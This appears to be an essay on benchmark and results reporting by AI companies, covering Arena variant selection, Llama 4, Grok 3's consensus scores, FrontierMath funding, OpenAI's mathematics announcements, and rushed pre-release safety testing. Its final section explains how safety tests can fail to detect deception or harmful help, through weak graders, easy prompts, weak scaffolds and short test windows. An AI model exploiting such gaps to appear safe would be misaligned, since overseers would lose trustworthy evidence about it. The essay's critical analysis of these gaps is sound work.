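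The organizers added that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This argument holds if Arena's voters want what other users want. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better on Arena. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did poorly in his own use. A company that selects among 27 variants by Arena rating may therefore pick the one Arena's voters like best, which might not be the most useful.

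### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example. When Meta released it in early April 2025, a version called Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

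Publishing the luckiest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, but people can at least use that model. In this case, the published rank belonged to a different model from the one released. More votes would have made the rank more precise, but it still would not have applied to the released version.

Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed people's trouble reproducing the results to differences between cloud services. A service can get different results if it runs a model with faulty software or unsuitable settings, but that can't explain why Meta entered a special version.

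Nine months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. By his account, the team raised its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests. This suggests that Meta chose versions to suit other tests as well as Arena. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to found his own company and disagreed with Meta's focus on language models. His remarks are good evidence that Meta mixed versions, but weaker evidence of how much this raised each score.

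The practice also hurt Meta. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that people discovered the discrepancy almost immediately. This was possible because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on Arena. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved, and Meta then reorganized its AI work. Meta reported its scores this way even though a high chance of being caught should discourage this kind of reporting.

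### Charts with unequal attempts

A company can also give its own model more attempts at each question than its rivals get. xAI did this in February 2025, when it reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME mathematics competition. The announcement labeled the score "cons@64" (consensus at 64), which means that the model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer is graded.

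Taking the most common answer from many attempts can help a great deal on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered across many numbers. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 26 times, and no wrong answer is likely to appear nearly as often. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, voting will make it more consistently wrong.

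Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores for both methods.

| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 86.6% | no score in the comparison |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The two Grok models seem to beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high when they get 64 attempts and it gets one. When each model gets one attempt, o3-mini-high comes first. The test has only 30 questions, so even o3-mini-high's nine-point lead over Grok 3 could be partly chance, but the results don't show that Grok 3 was better.

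Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the chart by saying that it followed OpenAI's practice. The format did resemble that of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which used solid bars for single attempts and shaded extensions for the consensus of 64. OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, 83% by consensus and 93% when another program picked the best of 1,000 answers. But OpenAI's chart compared its own models and gave both scores for each. According to Data Phoenix, a later OpenAI chart gave the older model, o1, 64 attempts to show that o3-mini-high could still beat it with one.

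Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *Grok Grok* that xAI was "more or less cheating" in the chart but was not lying. That seems right, because xAI published the single-attempt scores and named its method, so a careful reader could find the fair comparison. But someone who looked only at the tops of the bars would get the order wrong.

A consensus score can also be useful to a customer who can afford 64 attempts at an important problem, because it shows the performance they could get for the money. For the chart to be fair, the rival would then need 64 attempts too, or every model would need the same computing budget.

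Differences between test programs can mislead in the same way. Reiter (2025) says Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported, because OpenAI had changed the set-up. Reiter thinks the change might have been justifiable but made comparisons with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless.

### A test that the developer paid for

When OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, the most striking result it reported was a score above 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The next-best model had solved 2%. OpenAI had paid for the test, but many readers assumed it was independent because a research institute, Epoch AI, had created it.

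Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the arrangement a few weeks later. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

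Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known that OpenAI funded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the institute should have "pushed harder" to be open about the partnership. Epoch's lead mathematician could not yet vouch for o3's score.

A developer with access to the solutions could train a model on them. It could also use the problems to choose among versions of a model, which would inflate the score in the same way as choosing among variants on Arena. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders couldn't check.

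The 50 problems with hidden solutions were supposed to show whether a model had benefited from OpenAI's access. If it scored much better on the other 250, it probably had. But this comparison would reliably detect only a large advantage, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 percentage points for a model that can solve a quarter of the problems.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it within days, and it scored about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI's higher figure has more ordinary explanations than fabrication. When the company announced the model, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. This meant that the model had used far more computing power per question than customers would get. Epoch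 added that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, and that it may have tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The released model was also different. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles and had tested the December version, reported that OpenAI had given the public version less computing power and tuned it for chat. The December score could therefore be accurate for a model that customers never received, much as Llama 4's Arena rank was accurate for the version Meta had entered.

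The drop from 25% to 10% is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI misused its access. The answer key also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the original tiers and removed five more. The same page now discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

The developer that funded the test could see it when its rivals couldn't, and readers didn't know this when they first saw the score. Developer funding isn't bad in itself, since hard problems are expensive to write, and Epoch had approached several funders.

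### Habit, deception and disclosure

*Questionable practices in machine learning*, by Leech and colleagues (2024), lists more than forty ways to make a result look better without outright fraud, most of which fall under contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Publishing the best Arena variant is cherry-picking, and so is choosing the number of attempts that puts a model ahead. Presenting one version's score as another's is misreporting. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath created an opportunity for contamination but is not evidence that it occurred.

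The catalog classifies what people did rather than why. Someone who deceives readers knows that the readers will draw a false conclusion and publishes anyway. Much selective reporting probably begins less deliberately. A team that has to release one of several versions of a model naturally picks the one with the best scores. Someone else copies the format of last year's chart. Neither needs to think about how the choice biases the result.

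By this standard, testing variants on Arena looks like an ordinary practice that the rules encouraged. xAI's chart is harder to excuse because the people who made it must have known that the extra attempts changed the ranking, although they did label those attempts. Llama 4 comes closest to deception if LeCun's account is accurate. The worst fault in the FrontierMath case was secrecy about the funding, whatever OpenAI did with the problems.

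Readers could usually allow for the bias if they knew the missing facts, but in some cases a new measurement works better than a note disclosing them.

| Practice | What the company or organizer should publish | What would remove the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Testing many variants | The number tested and all their scores | A rating from votes cast after the choice |
| Ranking an unreleased version | The exact version behind each score | A test of the version that customers get |
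| Giving models unequal attempts | The number of attempts and the cost for each model | The same number or budget for every model |
| Funding or seeing the test | Who paid, who saw which problems, and when | New problems that no developer has seen |

A comparison by Epoch AI suggests that companies don't routinely inflate their scores on well-known tests that outsiders can easily repeat. Epoch compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the best available model from each of eight developers. None of the eight differed significantly, and on average the published scores were less than one point higher. Llama 4 Maverick's published score, for example, was 69.8% and Epoch's was 67%, a difference of one standard error. The comparison covers only one test and would miss a small exaggeration in any single model.

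Companies can also change how they present their results, and competition alone doesn't force them to hide unfavorable ones. In August 2026, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* examined xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6, which listed ten benchmarks with the best score on each in bold. Competitors had the best score on seven. According to a footnote, xAI had used the best available score for every rival model. Onyx had expected another flattering chart. xAI was still competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when it published the table.

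## Announcing results before others can check them

xAI's table for Grok 4.6 showed readers where rivals had done better, but anyone who wanted to confirm xAI's own numbers still had to rerun the tests. An announcement tells people that a result exists. A publication gives them what they need to check it, such as the exact claim and the proof, code or data behind it. By this definition, a preprint with a full proof is a publication and a launch video isn't. Companies often release both on the same day, but one that fears a rival has a reason to announce first and publish later, because users, investors and journalists react mainly to the announcement.

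People who hear an announcement can ask five questions about it:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Is it new?
3. Did the people announcing it credit the earlier work it builds on?
4. Did they disclose how they got it?
5. How many other attempts failed?

With most AI results, people argue about several questions at once, such as whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and whether the company has reported it fully. The answers can differ. A theorem may be new even though its proof reuses someone else's published idea, and a company can describe its method in detail but leave out the problems on which it failed. In mathematics, a formal proof checked in Lean can settle whether the result is correct. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry.

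### Ten Erdős problems that others had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). He added that it had made progress on eleven more.

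GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. *AI and Math State of the Art* quotes him calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had found existing papers.

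The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's staff needed to ask whether the results were new, and an email to Bloom might have been enough. Futurism's *Do the Math* compared what the model had done to copying someone else's homework. That is a little unfair, because finding a solution that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, but Weil's description of it was false.

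Particle.news reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing and that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked it. Rivals therefore helped publicize the error, although the explanation came from Bloom, who wasn't competing with OpenAI. There is no sign that a particular rival hurried Weil. Ordinary excitement could explain his post, since a social media post takes a minute to write and doesn't have to pass peer review.

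### The unit-distance problem

OpenAI handled its next big claim about an Erdős problem much better. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. For every positive ε, the number should be below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

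TensorFeed reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin had verified the argument, and that Sawin had shown δ could be 0.014. With that value, the extra factor n^δ doesn't reach 2 until there are about 3 × 10²¹ points, which helps explain why small examples had shown no sign of it. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose reasoning model, without training it on this problem or giving it special search tools. Bloom later co-wrote a paper that builds on the result.

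Credit was still a weak point. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof said it used ideas very similar to some in the literature without citing them. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew the earlier work. It is hard to say whether a language model "knew" a paper in this sense, but the people who publish its proof can search for related work first.

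OpenAI was under at least as much competitive pressure in May 2026 as in October 2025, but in May it had the proof checked before announcing it. The race therefore didn't make careless announcements unavoidable.

### Ten results and a missing history

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten more results, all from an internal version of its Astra model. They included a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of very many dimensions, and the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite groups can approximate in a particular way. OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean for each result.

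The dispute was about earlier work on the problems. OpenAI had originally written that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported two objections in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that the manuscript presented as its own, but Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that he and a collaborator had published it in 2016. The key step in the proof about groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, which Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge took as evidence that mathematicians had not been stuck.

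Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others". Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he instead blamed a "big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers on groups, called the new argument creative.

The missing citation is a fault, but Howlett's report doesn't establish that anyone left it out on purpose. Language models tend to present every idea as their own. But OpenAI had heard the same complaint about its May result, so by August it had good reason to look harder for earlier work. The company has since changed the sentence in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem", which is compatible with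 other people having made progress too.

OpenAI also called the ten results "a selection" and didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve, an omission Willison (2026) noticed. In February, by contrast, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had covered all ten problems in a challenge set by outside mathematicians, so readers knew how many problems the results were drawn from.

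The missing number of attempted problems also affects the cost. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison understood this as the limit for each problem, while Howlett took it as the total, which fits the current wording better. On Howlett's reading, each of the ten results would cost about $200. That figure apparently excludes the work of writing up and formalizing the arguments, and covers only successes. If the model had solved one problem in eleven, and each failure had cost as much as a success, the ten results would have cost $22,000, or $2,200 each. That is still very cheap for research, but eleven times what the announcement implied.

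### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid with a density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Its official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any of them is enough. A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that a flow can break down even though any force on it is smooth, in the sense that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

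On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D, with a Lean version. The hard part was keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but normally that force becomes infinite too, which proves nothing. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that stretches as it spirals inward. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

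The result is proved. Scientific American noted that it settles the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined a version without an outside force. It wasn't clear whether researchers could extend the method to that version.

OpenAI's account of how the work began is unusually direct evidence of race pressure. On September 1, the company heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It was also impressed by a new model it had been training since August 28, and it launched an effort on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalizing the proof took another 17 hours.

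The rumor was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately, had proved a breakdown for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, again with a smooth outside force. They had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them on September 6, after finishing its own proof. It had been racing against a result that didn't exist, much as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey feared being scooped far more often than they were.

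The two sides agree on most of these dates but disagree about credit and conduct. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex, into which they put all their drafts. By his account, OpenAI staff first told him that their model had received only the problem statement. He says he learned during the conversation that a whole team had worked on the problem, trying easier ones first and using an enormous amount of computing power. When he asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, the staff replied that the model had not looked up user data but did not answer the question about training.

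The use of an outside force also alarmed Buckmaster. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened up that approach, and he knew of almost nobody else using it to attack Navier–Stokes. According to the technology news site TNW, Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI wanted to exclude Alpöge because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and that he himself heard remarks he took as threats to his career. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and wasn't accusing anyone of it.

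OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. By its account, it offered to release the results simultaneously with the pair, recognize their priority and show them all of its prompts. It publicly credited them with the Euler result that involves an outside force.

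At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins. He said the model had solved its own version of the Euler problem, one with no outside force, by a totally different method. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge were using.

That similarity is weak evidence that private drafts reached the model. OpenAI says it gave all four official statements to different groups of agents, and statements C and D allow an outside force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's denial, because only the company can inspect its training data. TNW noted that OpenAI disputes Buckmaster's description of the private conversations and that no independent account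 has emerged.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) said the wider problem is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If they come to believe they can't, some will avoid the best tools and others will publish sooner.

Buckmaster and Alpöge found their Euler proof on August 15 and checked it in Lean a week later. They had hoped to spend weeks turning the model's output into a readable paper, but they released it early, on September 7. Buckmaster apologized for the writing, which he blamed on outside pressure. They held back a further result because its Lean check hadn't finished. The threat of losing priority therefore made the paper harder to read but didn't lead them to skip checking that it was correct. This explanation comes from one participant, though he had little to gain by drawing attention to how badly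 the paper was written.

OpenAI was more open about its failed attempts this time than it had been in August. It disclosed that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, of which about 130 billion went into resolving Navier–Stokes. The other 57% went to other work, including the Euler problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six open Millennium problems, but a success rate of one in six would be misleading because the company moved agents off the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, leaving those attempts unfinished.

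### Hundreds of results at once

Later in September, OpenAI told mathematicians that its model had produced many more significant results, without publishing them or giving details. A mathematician who knows only that a company has solved many problems can't tell whether hers is among them, or whether to spend another year on it.

OpenAI published the results on October 6. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) described the 372 as groups of results and reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

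The 372 are families of related results, while the 4,000 are individual problems, so dividing one by the other (9.3%) doesn't give the share of problems the model solved. If the model settled two related conjectures and OpenAI published three manuscripts about them, that would be two problems, one family and three manuscripts. Counting families would then understate the number of problems solved, and counting manuscripts would overstate it.

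The catalog contains examples of this. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists part of it by subject:

| Subject | Families | Manuscripts | Manuscripts per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 | 1.8 |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Selected related topics | 26 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Whole release | 372 | 722 | 1.9 |

The 9.3% success rate is best read as a rough indication, because the families don't match the original problems one to one. One family covers both the Courtade–Kumar and the Hellinger conjectures, so it may account for two of the problems. Another includes a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is at most 9/4. That is a great improvement on earlier limits, but it doesn't establish the exact value. If the average family answered two of the original problems,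 the success rate would be about 19%. If half of the families contained only partial progress, the rate of complete solutions would be under 5%.

Even a rough denominator helps mathematicians decide whether to use the model. At a success rate of one in eleven, a mathematician with a similar problem could expect the model to fail but might well try it anyway. Whether that rate applies to her problem depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000, since problems chosen because they looked promising would give a higher rate than a random selection.

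The number of attempts per problem matters too. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). That makes those results less likely to be the best of hundreds of tries, but it doesn't cover the rest. The company also said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed problem took as much, OpenAI used about 32 hours' worth for every family it published.

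The errors are harder to count. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, 0.4% of the total, because of a single wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

A rate measured after one day is also a minimum. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share of results with formal proofs at about a third, and OpenAI said it would add more. If the same share applies to manuscripts, about 480 of the 722 had no formal proof. One specialist spending two weeks on each would need more than 18 years to check them all. OpenAI had warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", which was fair, but it left other people to find out which ones.

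### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI had taken advice before the October release. It approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead. The group became the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. AGMAI says its nine members, who include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid.

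AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, a week before OpenAI's release. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians normally do. Most of the detailed advice is for proofs that nobody yet understands.

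| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of October 6 |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas | OpenAI promised better citations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts for each result | OpenAI called it "an internal frontier model" and mentioned no prompts in its announcement |
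| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | 10 summaries |
| Publish the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones lack it | Formal proofs for about a third, and a general warning about the rest |
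| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The right-hand column comes mainly from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company made a real effort to report cost and failed attempts, after disclosing little or nothing about them in August. It did much less to explain its method. The ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the families, even if each is from a different family. Prompts matter because they show how much help the model had from people, one of the points on which Buckmaster and OpenAI disagreed. Solving a problem from its statement alone shows a very different ability from solving it with a suggested approach.

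AGMAI also urged companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, because the work of reading, checking and explaining the proofs falls on mathematicians. Whether OpenAI complied is a matter of judgment. Its August announcement began with an offer of free ChatGPT access for researchers and described Astra as "our next major model". In September it said it was publishing the Navier–Stokes proof partly to tell the world what to expect from upcoming models. The October announcement was plainer, but it still mentioned a product by measuring computing power in hours of ChatGPT Pro. A figure in dollars or arithmetic operations would have been easier to compare with other companies' work.

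Three weeks later OpenAI changed its approach again. On October 26 it released three discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study the results, and it followed their advice on how to release each one. This is closer to what AGMAI wanted. Yet one heading reads "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false", with no qualification. A reader who saw only that heading would not learn that OpenAI regarded the manuscripts as raw data, which needs interpretation before anyone draws a conclusion.

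### The case for releasing results quickly

AGMAI's first principle is that companies should release significant results "as soon as possible", so even the critics did not want OpenAI to withhold the proofs until it had polished them.

The strongest reason to announce results early is that other people can use them. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that built on its unit-distance result from May. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. In another, a different team proved a limit on how quickly a computer can find the two points in a collection that are farthest apart. If OpenAI had held its proof back for a year of journal review, these papers would probably have come later.

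Delaying an announcement can also leave people working from false assumptions. The paper about the farthest points assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take a very long time to solve. OpenAI's October 26 disproof of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis rules out the strong version too. Anyone who relies on such an assumption would want to know immediately that it is false.

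Errors may also surface faster in the open. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts is dated September 18, more than two weeks before the release, and OpenAI withdrew it a day after the release. The false claim about the ten Erdős problems lasted only a few days because it was specific enough for Bloom to recognize as false.

These are good arguments for publishing a full proof early, but much weaker ones for an early headline. Nobody could build on the unnamed results that OpenAI was reported to have in September, or check them for errors. In August, OpenAI could have released the same ten proofs on the same day without claiming that there had been no progress for a decade.

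A company usually doesn't have to skip formalization to publish quickly. The Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to formalize, and Quanta Magazine reported that Anthropic had cut the time for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days in September to 30 hours in November. A company that publishes hundreds of results may still have to choose between waiting and releasing some of them unchecked. AGMAI accepts releasing unchecked results if the company clearly labels each paper.

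### What a formal proof settles

Of the five questions, a formal proof settles only whether the result is correct, and only if the formal statement matches the announced one. Lean can confirm that OpenAI proved statement C, but mathematicians can still disagree about whether C is the problem they most wanted to solve.

Lean can't detect that a theorem is old. If OpenAI had formalized all ten Erdős solutions in October 2025, Lean would have accepted every one, and Weil's post would have been just as wrong. Lean doesn't check citations either, and the sphere-packing result that Miller complained about came with a Lean proof. A formal proof may help a little with credit, but only if specialists look through its steps for ideas they recognize.

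The finished proof also contains no record of how the company found it, including the prompts, the rumor that started the work and the thousands of problems on which the model made no progress. Readers depend on the developer's choice of what to disclose about these.

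## Safety tests carried out against a release date

Because nobody can formally prove that a chatbot is safe to release, developers test it before launch and report the results in a system card. These results can go wrong in the same ways as any other reported result, for instance if the developer tested a different version from the one it released. But a good safety result usually means that the test found no unsafe behavior, such as helping with a weapon, deceiving the user or exceeding instructions. That result supports a release only if the test could have detected such behavior.

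A company that wants a high mathematics score gives its model plenty of computing power, as OpenAI did for o3's first result on FrontierMath. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a low score allows the launch to go ahead, so a company in a hurry has less reason to get the model to perform as well as it can.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

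(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with no failures in n tests. That rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
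| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |

The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes an automatic grader that decides whether each answer broke the company's policies. If such a grader caught only 60% of failures, 100 clean trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5%, not 3%. If it always missed one type of failure, running more trials would not reveal that type.

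The requests also have to be hard enough, because a model could handle every easy one perfectly and still give harmful answers to a determined user. OpenAI's card says that recent models do very well on its standard set of harmful requests, so the company built a more challenging set to measure further progress.

Testing with weak tools can underestimate what a model can do, even over many attempts. A model might complete a dangerous task in 20% of attempts with a good scaffold (the software around the model) but in only 1% with a basic one. A tester who makes 100 attempts with the basic scaffold has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. More attempts would eventually reveal the 1% rate, but finding the 20% rate requires the better scaffold. Building it takes time, so the length of the testing period matters.

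### Days instead of months

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. Its eight sources were OpenAI employees or outside testers. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

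The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The report is good evidence of haste and fairly direct evidence of race pressure, although the sources were anonymous. It is weaker evidence that the results became less reliable. GPT-4 is a single point of comparison, and the two figures may not measure the same thing, since six months could be the whole testing period and a few days could be one tester's share of it.

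Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a person familiar with GPT-4's safety tests, who said they uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in. This suggests that a shorter test would have missed something important. The article also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team ran the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. Sending invitations early makes an unwelcome result harder to act on, though it doesn't make the test less accurate.

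OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could be true of some tests. If testers spent most of the two months on GPT-4 sending prompts and reading the answers, software that worked ten times as fast would have produced the same finding in about six days.

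Automation helps less when a test needs a lot of preparation. Testers may fine-tune a model on specially collected data and bring in outside experts to find out whether someone could adapt it to help develop a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the *Financial Times* report, had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini described how GPT-4o performed on one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly.

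A reader of the o3-mini report therefore couldn't tell how dangerous a fine-tuned o3-mini would be. The report omitted this information rather than giving a false result. But GPT-4o is a poor substitute for o3-mini, because the test is meant to find out whether a more capable model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

The sources also objected that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, versions of a model saved before its training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may have been true for some launches and not others, and outsiders would have to test both the checkpoint and the final model to know.

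### What outside evaluators could see

METR, which tests models for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, usually describes how it carried out its tests. Its reports on OpenAI's models show that its access improved between early 2025 and mid-2026.

| Model | METR's report | What METR disclosed about its test |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | It could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities |
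| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | It received an earlier checkpoint a week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | It had a "relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | It reviewed the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | It estimated the model's abilities only within a wide range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning |

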